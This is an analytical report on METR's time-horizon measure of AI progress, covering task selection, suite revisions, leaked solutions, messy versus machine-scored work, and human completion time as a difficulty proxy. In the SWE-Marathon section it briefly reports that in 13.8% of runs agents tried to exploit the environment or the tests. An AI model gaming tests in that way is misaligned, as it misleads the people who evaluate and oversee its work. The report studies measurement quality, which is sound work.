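A developer who keeps only the tasks that models are about to learn makes current models look worse than they are and makes progress look faster. In an invented example, current models can do three of ten possible tasks of the same length, models will learn four more within two years, and they will not learn the other three until later. Over those two years, success on all ten tasks rises from 30% to 70%, while success on the four tasks the developer keeps rises from 0% to 100%.

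METR's suite is less extreme because it contains many tasks that models solved long ago, and because the researchers wrote all the SWAA tasks before seeing any model attempt them. The bias should be strongest among the long tasks, where developers have the most reason to look for tasks that the best models still fail.

Selection may also affect which domains have benchmarks. In its study of other domains, METR considered it plausible that developers publish benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months. If so, a survey of available benchmarks would cover mostly fast-moving fields, even if AI performance on many kinds of work is improving slowly or not at all.

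Automatic scoring introduces another bias through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. A program that can score a task in an evaluation can also score it in training, and Kwa points out that developers now use reinforcement learning extensively. To build a suite that did not overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would have to create automatically scored tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies use, which is hard.

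METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work in the same field, even if the models have seen none of the test tasks, because developers can easily train on similar ones. METR did not know how large this gap is, or whether it is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of improvement.

If the gap stays constant, the suite will overstate the level of ability but not its growth. If developers keep extending this training to more kinds of scorable task, and work that no program can score benefits less, the gap will widen and the suite will overstate growth too. The gap might close if the training generalises in the way Rein thought possible. Results on the suite can't show which of these will happen, because all of its tasks are automatically scored.

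Some benchmark developers instead filter out problems that the best language models of the time can solve, as was done for HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. This makes models look worse, compared with people, than they would on an unfiltered set. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* lists the practice among the reasons for building a different kind of measure. METR also noted that the developers of some visual puzzles deliberately made them harder for AI systems than for people, so the puzzles may not represent valuable work.

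Terminal-Bench falls between HCAST and these tests. Bercovich, who reviews its tasks, wants them to be adversarial, meaning that the author should state a clear goal and give the agent no help in reaching it. He also expects authors to try a task on several leading models and show interesting failures. The rubric for the third version rejects almost anything an average undergraduate could solve within a few days, and he thinks many tasks he reviewed for the second version would now be too easy.

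According to Bercovich, agents can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but an interactive program that people find simple can stop an agent. A developer who removes whatever current models can do will drop the log analysis and keep the interactive program, so the time horizon measured on the resulting suite would be too short. METR's preference for text-based work has the opposite effect, so two suites of "realistic terminal tasks" could give very different time horizons for the same model.

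### The change of tasks in January 2026

METR's revision of its suite in January 2026 was a natural experiment in how much task selection matters. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, only 102 had been in the old one unchanged. METR generally changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring contained errors or an agent could easily cheat on it. Older models' estimates fell and newer models' estimates rose:

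| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

With the doubling time since 2023 down from 165 to 131 days, the horizon grew 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

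METR replaced its evaluation software when it changed the tasks, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the two effects. On the old tasks, the new software alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with the old software, which isolates the effect of the tasks. The new tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to about 6 minutes and raised o3's from 94 to 116 minutes, so o3's horizon went from about 10 times GPT-4o's to almost 20 times. The third model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, fell 35% with the old software, so the new software cannot explain its decline.

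Kwa and colleagues had expected the choice of tasks to have little effect on the slope, but here the two ends of the line moved in opposite directions. This could happen if the new short tasks were hard for their length and the new long tasks were easy for theirs.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a definition that explains why neither doubling time is the correct one. They start from a distribution of tasks, D. For an AI system j, the success curve is:

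p_j(t) = the average probability that j solves a task drawn from D, among tasks that take people time t

The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which a system's probability of success, p_j(t), equals one half. It therefore depends on the task distribution D as much as on the system. The doubling times of 131 and 165 days describe different collections of tasks, and neither is closer to a true value because METR has never specified D precisely.

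METR's explanation is consistent with this. It called the shift a natural consequence of updating the tasks without "a rigid selection criteria". It accepted a slight change in what it was estimating because it considered the new suite better, and added that the revision had shown how important it is to define the task distribution.

The published confidence intervals do not cover uncertainty about how tasks are selected. METR calculates them by resampling its existing task families, tasks and runs, which shows how the result would vary among suites chosen in the same way. The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR points out, that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the old and new suites overlap substantially.

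Nguyen and Fithian's results also suggest why GPT-4's horizon moved so much. They reanalysed the 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is almost flat between about two and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI systems. GPT-4's horizon lies within this range on both suites, so a small change in success rates moves its 50% point a long way. This makes the starting point of the post-2023 trend especially sensitive to the choice of tasks.

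The revision replaced some software tasks with others from the same collection, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. Extending the measurement from software to remote work in general would change the tasks much more. There is little reason to expect the growth rate to stay the same, though the January result doesn't show whether it would be faster or slower.

### Thin spots and public solutions

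Critics have also pointed out that the results for particular models depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, noted that the best models' horizons had risen from about one hour to four hours that year, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. Many of these were capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. Only six of the 14 took between two and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six but succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours. The fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes.

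With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can lengthen a horizon considerably. The HCAST paper describes each task, so the post argued that a company could raise its score by training on security contests and machine learning problems. It did not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. Companies were already training for those skills for commercial reasons, and the post argued that this made the trend less likely to hold for other work.

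The post also suggested that the logistic curve itself produced the exponential trend, but other curves give an exponential trend too. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the trend came from the roughly even spread of task lengths on a logarithmic scale, combined with raw scores that rise roughly linearly over time. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any single curve and found wider intervals but a similar trend. The post's author came to accept that the choice of curve probably did not matter, but still saw the match between the suite's topics and the companies' priorities as the greater risk. One of the METR paper's authors also replied, ranking the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of the reasons people overrate time horizons.

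Training data may contain solutions to the tasks themselves, not just material on the same topics. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that 64 HCAST tasks, about 34%, have public solutions, despite METR's stated preference for unpublished ones. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and for another ten only the problems were public. Models may have memorised some answers, and Witkin argues that this would have inflated their scores on some tasks and not others, so success no longer clearly indicates ability. METR did not comment before his article appeared. It keeps the contents of most tasks unpublished to make such leaks less likely, but that does not help when the problem was already public.

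Leaked tasks could affect the growth rate of models' time horizons as well as their level. The HCAST contributor observed that newer models' training data can only contain more of the benchmark than older models' data, so memorisation would make the trend too steep. To test this, the contributor repeated METR's analysis using only the tasks that METR had classed as fully private. In the first version of this reanalysis, the projected date for a one-month horizon was mid-2039, or mid-2032 if the trend started with GPT-4o.

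Two of the paper's authors replied that the filter had also removed SWAA, and with it every task that models before GPT-4 could do. This left two years of data instead of six. One calculated that using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3, and that the shorter period widens them by another factor of three, for a combined factor of 6.9. When he ran the analysis without SWAA and RE-Bench, the 80% interval for reaching a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. With both sets restored, the horizon doubled roughly every eight months, close to the original estimate of seven.

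The contributor then restored SWAA and changed the target from a calendar month of 730 hours to a working month of 167. The dates moved to mid-2030 for the whole trend, half a year later than with all the tasks, and to mid-2029 for models since GPT-4o, two years later. Growth was slower on private tasks, as expected if models had memorised public ones, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

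METR kept the suite small because of the cost, having spent more than $150,000 on human baselines alone. The author who calculated the error bars said the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. His co-author added that the team was less confident that its results carried over to real software work than it was in any of its findings about its own tasks, including the exact horizons.

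## Cleanly specified, machine-scored tasks and messier work

The tasks in METR's suite have a clear goal, a self-contained environment and a score that a program can compute. A job can have any two of these properties without the third, although people often call the combination "well specified".

An engineer asked to train "a good small model" can do the work on one machine and measure the model's error with a program, but "good" also includes requirements that nobody has written down. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model could reach its error target and still be useless if it took a minute to produce each token.

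An engineer who keeps a large computing system running fast has a clear goal, and a program can measure the speed. But the environment is not self-contained. The load rises and falls, and parts of the system fail for reasons unrelated to the engineer's changes, so if performance drops after a change, the engineer may not know whether the change caused it.

A technical writer documenting a software function can know exactly what to explain and have all the code, but the work is hard to score automatically because a program cannot easily judge whether the explanation is clear.

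### The messiness analysis

Kwa and colleagues call such features of real work messiness. When they read failed runs, they noticed that agents often could not tell whether a solution was right unless the task included a test or another easy check. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each probe was costly. Agents also rarely looked for information before they needed it. The instructions for one task mentioned documentation for an unfamiliar programming interface, but agents guessed at the commands and read the documentation only after an error.

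To measure the effect of messiness, two contractors and a researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 factors that they expected to make real work harder for agents. A task's messiness score is the number of these factors present. Half of the factors concern the environment.

| Aspect of the task | Factors |
|---|---|
| Goal | Useful solutions must meet unstated requirements; the scoring rules are partly hidden |
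| Environment | It changes by itself; the task needs real-time coordination; an opponent exploits mistakes; a resource is limited; the agent cannot easily start again; early mistakes are likely to be irreversible; causes are hard to tell apart; the agent must gather new information |
| Scoring and feedback | Scoring is not purely automatic; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| Other | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; the situation is novel; the agent must modify itself or its tools; the agent must permanently improve itself |

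Agents did worse on messier HCAST tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain. The trend over time was similar for messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

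The level result is fairly convincing, but the trend result is weak evidence about real work because the suite contains no very messy tasks. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A task needed only a few factors to count as messier, so the analysis compared clean tasks with slightly messy ones. If success kept falling by 8 percentage points per factor, the success rate on a research paper would be 47 to 96 points below that on an average task of the same length. An agent that succeeds half the time on the average task cannot fall by 96 points, so the relationship cannot stay linear that far beyond the data.

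The messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores, so the comparison on tasks under an hour leaves out much of the little messiness in the suite. That comparison is of success rates, and Kwa and colleagues did not give a separate doubling time for each group. The analysis also could not show much about the effect of machine scoring, because a program scores every task in the suite.

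The researchers chose factors that seemed to trouble the models of the time, so they may predict less well for models released much later. Even for the models of the time, the predictions could be wrong. In one HCAST task, the solver searches a folder of papers for a fact in the "AR report". METR made a messier version by scrambling the file and folder names and asking the solver to look through all the resources. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed, whereas the vaguer instructions made it search more widely.

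### Code that passes its tests

A randomised trial in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. A follow-up, *Research Update* (2025), tested the effect of automatic scoring directly. METR gave 18 issues (requests to fix or add something in a software project) from the trial to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues came from two large projects, and the original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours.

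The agent submitted its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. METR ran the original developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, and 38% of attempts passed (95% interval of ±19 percentage points). Staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but none was ready to merge.

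| Problem found in review | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. One new function for cutting up strings behaved exactly like the human version, but the agent had not tested or documented it adequately and had ignored an existing helper function. The reviewers estimated that attempts that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, a third of the time the original developers had spent. The agent's code therefore still had some value, though the estimate is rough and the reviewers were not the projects'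 maintainers.

The 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is consistent with the time horizon of about an hour that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programming itself was apparently no harder than on the METR suite, and the shortfall came from requirements that the tests did not cover. Both projects have unusually strict standards, so the shortfall might be smaller in a small company's code or a personal script.

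### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a larger study that replaced METR's own reviewers with people who maintain the code. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which people had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

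Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half the changes that passed the tests. The result was nearly the same when METR counted a change as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests can reject other correct ones. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. When it asked them about failed changes for 27 issues, they would have accepted a change for only one issue, and correcting for this left the results much the same.

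METR then converted both sets of scores into 50% time horizons, using the completion times that SWE-bench Verified lists for its issues:

| Model | Horizon with automatic tests | Horizon with maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
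| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

If the horizon based on maintainers' decisions stayed seven times shorter, which is METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would lag by 2.8 doublings. That is about 18 months at the long-run doubling time of 196 days and eight months at the recent one of 89 days. The ratio is very uncertain because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified fall within a narrow range of lengths, and a horizon of two minutes is shorter than even the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues assigned to its shortest category.

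The study does not show whether the gap is a fixed factor. The automatic scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, which would mean a widening gap, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best at their release. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones. The 95% interval for the difference between the two doubling times ran from −158 months to 2 months, too wide to be informative.

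The reasons for rejection did change. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. This sequence is consistent with maintainers' scores following the automatic scores after a delay, but five models are too few to establish that. GPT-5 does not fit the sequence well, since it was much weaker on quality than the recent Claude models. METR has not repeated the comparison with models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

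The gap also depends on how people use the agents. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, so it does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. For forecasts of how much work agents could complete unsupervised, however, the maintainers' standard is closer to what an employer would need.

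### Large projects with exact specifications

On some software projects that would take people weeks or months, agents have done much better than expected from their measured time horizons. These projects have unusually clear goals and tests that cover the work in fine detail.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announces a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI. An agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly, including on hidden tests. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and compression tools. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need two to 17 weeks.

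Such a success is unlikely under METR's curve. An agent with an average length slope and the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4.7, has a 16% chance of completing a task of two working weeks and a 3% chance of completing one of 17 weeks. One success would not contradict the curve, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% across MirrorCode, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Every model still failed the most complex programs.

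The human times in this comparison are estimates, since nobody timed engineers on the programs. Models have also probably seen some of the original source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents had rebuilt several programs with no sign of it and failed on others that showed signs, so memorisation alone does not explain the scores.

Developers have reported similar results outside benchmarks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents used almost 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing to write 100,000 lines. The compiler can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler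 system. Lattner thought the code looked like a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce.

The largest case is Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using agents to translate the whole code base from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and agents reviewed each change twice, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Nothing compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 errors took about 12 more hours. The whole job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*, which quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would need a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, but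 some of his account can be checked. He had said the Rust version was running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy.

Such projects take people a long time partly because they are large. Much of a translation between programming languages consists of short pieces, like METR's thousand mathematics problems, and Sumner split the work among 64 parallel agents. Only the parts that depend on one another, such as the errors that appeared when the pieces were compiled together, resemble the long tasks in METR's suite. The year a team would need is therefore a poor estimate of how hard the project is for agents.

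Exact tests also solve a problem that Kwa and colleagues saw in failed runs, where agents could not tell whether their work was correct. An agent rebuilding a program can compare its version's output with the original's at every step. Carlini found that his tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Carlini and Sumner also each designed the process for dividing and checking their agents' work, which messier jobs would leave to the agent.

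However, clear goals and thorough tests do not guarantee success. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of agent and model on 20 projects that they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The projects included a C compiler with 896 tests and a translation of Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many computers, with about 3,600. Each combination attempted each project five times, and none passed on more than 30% of its attempts. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, whose success rate fell with task length at the average rate, would have a 26% chance of success at 40 hours and 5% at 400, so these scores are not clearly out of line with METR's curve. Several of the models were also newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

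The conditions differed from those of the successful projects, which could explain the lower scores. Agents had between two and ten hours per project, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on gotree alone. Many runs ended early because the agent declared the task impossible, failed to check its own work or simply stopped. In 13.8% of runs, agents tried to exploit the environment or the tests, a risk that grows when agents have hours to look for weaknesses in the scoring.

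Success on MirrorCode may carry over to other work less well than success on METR's own tasks. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone who worked on MirrorCode wrote that it had turned out less representative than the existing suite. Unlike most paid software work, MirrorCode tasks begin with a finished program whose every output the new one must match. Lattner expects agents to take over much of the rewriting and translation of existing code, and he thinks this will make the design and long-term care of software more important.

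## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

The Bun rewrite showed that human time can be a poor guide to how hard a project is for agents. Yet every time horizon relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems. How well this assumption holds depends on the kind of work and on whose time is measured.

### Why METR chose time

In an interview, Filan asked Rein why METR had not used another scale, such as people's own ratings of difficulty, the years of education a task requires or the share of people who succeed at it. Rein said METR had compared some alternatives but far from all. He expected ratings and success rates mostly to reflect how much expertise a task demands, which ordinary benchmarks already measure. Models that solve Mathematics Olympiad problems rate highly by that standard, but they can fail at tasks only slightly harder than booking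 a flight.

METR wanted a scale that would reveal this weakness. It therefore gives each task to people who already have the relevant skills, to minimize the effect of expertise on the result. Rein described what remains as something like the number of actions a task takes, though he thought that number would be hard to define.

Filan objected that measuring difficulty by completion time compresses its range. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who has learned how. The two tasks count as equally long, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR does want to factor expertise out. A time horizon therefore does not indicate how scarce or well paid the skill behind a task is, which matters for economic questions.

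### Difficulty without a clock

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, infers how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many test takers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that test taker j answers question i correctly is:

P = σ(a_i · (θ_j − b_i))

Here θ_j is the test taker's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty, and a_i measures how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. The predictions depend on θ_j and b_i only through their difference, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale also has no natural unit.

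METR's curve has the same shape, but Kwa and colleagues replaced b_i with the logarithm of human time. Ability then becomes the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives the scale a unit. They also fitted one slope per agent instead of one per task, so there are fewer parameters to estimate. An agent's horizon no longer depends on which other agents took the test. However, the fit cannot correct the error when human time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty.

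Researchers can check METR's use of human time as a measure of difficulty by inferring difficulty from AI results alone and comparing the two. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, did this for the 170 tasks in the original METR suite, analysed together with four other benchmarks. A straight line between inferred difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Converted into hours using this line, the models' abilities doubled about every six months.

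This is good evidence for the METR suite as a whole. But its tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a line can fit that whole range well yet fit part of it poorly. Nguyen and Fithian, who allowed the line to bend, found the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. They estimate that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The conversion that Liu and colleagues apply to GDPval also comes entirely from METR's tasks, so they assume that a unit of difficulty corresponds to the same amount of human time in office work as in software.

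### The condition and METR's test for it

A time horizon is meaningful only if human completion time strongly predicts which tasks AI systems fail. In its study of other domains, METR tested this condition by estimating the length slope, β, for each model on a benchmark. It excluded the benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β under 0.25. At a β of 0.25, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by only 1.28, compared with about 1.8 on the METR suite.

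A small β makes the horizon extremely sensitive to small errors. Suppose that a few faulty questions raise an agent's success rate at its true horizon from 50% to 60%. The log-odds rise by 0.41, so the estimated horizon moves by 0.41/β doublings:

| Length slope (β) | Shift in doublings | Estimated horizon grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 8 | more than 250 |

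The 0.25 threshold is a rule of thumb. The test also requires scores for individual tasks or groups of tasks, but many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. In those cases, including the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own suite. The horizons for these benchmarks therefore assume the condition that the test is supposed to check.

A benchmark can also pass the test even if its times are unreliable. For LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, Kwa assigned typical times of eight, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews. The slope, β, was much steeper than on the METR suite. For the slopes to match, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones rather than five, which METR considered unlikely. It suspected that the hard problems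 are harder in ways other than length. A high β means that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, but length may not be the reason.

### Whose time counts

Kwa and colleagues tested how familiarity with a codebase affects completion time, using five real issues from one of METR's repositories and splitting one issue into two tasks. The maintainers recorded how long their own fixes took. METR then paid outside contractors, from the same pool that supplied its human baselines, to attempt some of the same issues. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers.

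The team made a similar check on SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The table combines the two comparisons.

| Task | Time for someone who knows the code | Contractors' time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error in saving a plot | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| Write comments in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |
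| One half of the issue that METR split | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, not ready to merge | about 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, "under 15 minutes" (4 tasks) | 3.9 minutes (estimate) | 33 minutes | 8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, "1–4 hours" (2 tasks) | 120 minutes (estimate) | 132 minutes | 1.1 |

On METR's own issues, the success rates of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. No model completed the comment-writing task in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed only five minutes. However, the contractors often struggled because they had to ask what the tools were, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. A model that became better at using context could therefore improve greatly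 on such tasks without any change in the contractors' times.

Time horizons on work like this would be 5 to 18 times shorter if measured in maintainers' time. This is a delay of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about 15 to 27 months at the long-run doubling time of 196 days and seven to 12 months at 89 days. The sample is tiny, however, and the gap should be smaller on METR's suite, which METR designs to need little context. Differences in skill have the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are probably much better than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured task lengths, and Kwa expects the top engineers at AI companies to be faster still.

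If familiarity sped up every task by the same factor, it would change the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. In the table, the factor appears to be larger for short tasks, probably because learning how a code base works takes about as long for a small fix as for a large one, so the growth rate changes too. An agent that progressed from the shortest SWE-bench Verified category to the "1–4 hours" category would have a horizon 31 times longer (4.9 doublings) according to the annotators, but only four times longer (two doublings) according to the contractors.

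The published trends differ in the same direction. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on the METR suite. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.8 to 51 minutes, and about sixfold on the METR suite, from 6.4 to 39 minutes. The annotators' underestimates for easy tasks are more than large enough to explain the difference in doubling times, although the evidence for them comes from only six tasks. A doubling time therefore depends on the reference population, the people whose completion times define the scale.

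The instructions also affect completion times. The researchers watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The timer for the SWAA steps excluded the general instructions. Reading time unrelated to a task's difficulty may contribute to the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

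### Estimates and failed attempts

Nguyen and Fithian report that the human completion times for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, or about 66, are expert estimates, because METR had no valid measurement. According to METR (2026), 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have estimated times, compared with about one in five of the shorter tasks.

Errors in the estimated lengths of the long tasks affect the recent trend much more than the long-run one. If the true lengths were half the estimates, progress from a one-hour to a 16-hour horizon would be three doublings instead of four, and the doubling time would be 119 days instead of 89. The full series since GPT-2 covers about 15 doublings, so losing one would only lengthen the long-run doubling time from 196 days to about 210. Kwa argues in his note for METR that even errors that grow with task length would not affect the long-run doubling time much,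 because task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000.

A task that half of people fail and the rest complete in an hour seems harder than one that everybody completes in an hour. In its study of other domains, METR corrects for this by calculating the expected total time if people tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded. If a share p succeeds and every attempt takes time t, the expected total is t/p. On OSWorld, where people succeeded 72% of the time, this multiplied every task's time by 1.38. For the hardest question in a mathematics contest, the factor was ten, because METR estimated that a strong contestant would solve it one time in ten.

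METR does not apply this correction to its own suite, where about half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed. Kwa and colleagues concluded that many people had failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as lacking a particular skill, being interrupted or getting bored. The payment scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up, because they could earn more on another task. The contractors' time horizon, calculated in the same way as for models, was only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers considered the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

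Correcting for failed attempts would lengthen the time estimates most for the longest tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. If some of the failures reflect real difficulty, leaving them out makes METR underestimate both the horizons of the best models and the pace of improvement. Leaving them out also complicates comparisons between fields, since METR has corrected the lengths of some other benchmarks but not its own. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, could offer a compromise by treating a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. Rein thinks METR would need many more attempts at each task to use it well.

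### Where the proxies break down

Three benchmarks in METR's study failed or nearly failed the condition, and for two of them the researchers had used a substitute for human completion time.

Video-MME asks questions about videos, and METR measured time by the length of the video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in these two groups are 80 seconds and 42 minutes, the odds of success halved over about five doublings of video length, which implies a β of about 0.15. METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On another benchmark, LongVideoBench, models usually did worse on videos of eight to 15 seconds than on videos of up to a minute.

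A person with a video player can skip to the relevant part, so the length of a video is a poor measure even of human time. To test whether irrelevant footage explained the result, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, whose developers had marked the segments needed to answer each question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero. METR suspects that longer footage does not require more reasoning, because the questions stay about the same length. METR could not find human completion times for these benchmarks, so the results show that video length fails as a proxy but leave open whether human time would also fail.

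For SWE-Lancer, the price of each freelance job stood in for human completion time. Price did not correlate with model success, which surprised METR because the work resembles HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. Price may have been a poor guide to hours, since it also depends on what a client will pay and what a freelancer will accept. Alternatively, price may track hours well, but hours may not predict difficulty on these jobs. Timing freelancers on the same jobs would distinguish between the two explanations. METR recommends reporting how much money a model earns instead of a "task value horizon".

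For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, experts estimated how long each question takes. These estimates appeared strongly related to difficulty for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The relationship disappeared once models saturated the benchmark, so the estimates did not capture what makes the last few questions hard. METR suggested that the cause might be label noise, meaning wrong answers in the answer key, which greater ability does not help with. A few questions that depend on an obscure fact would have the same effect.

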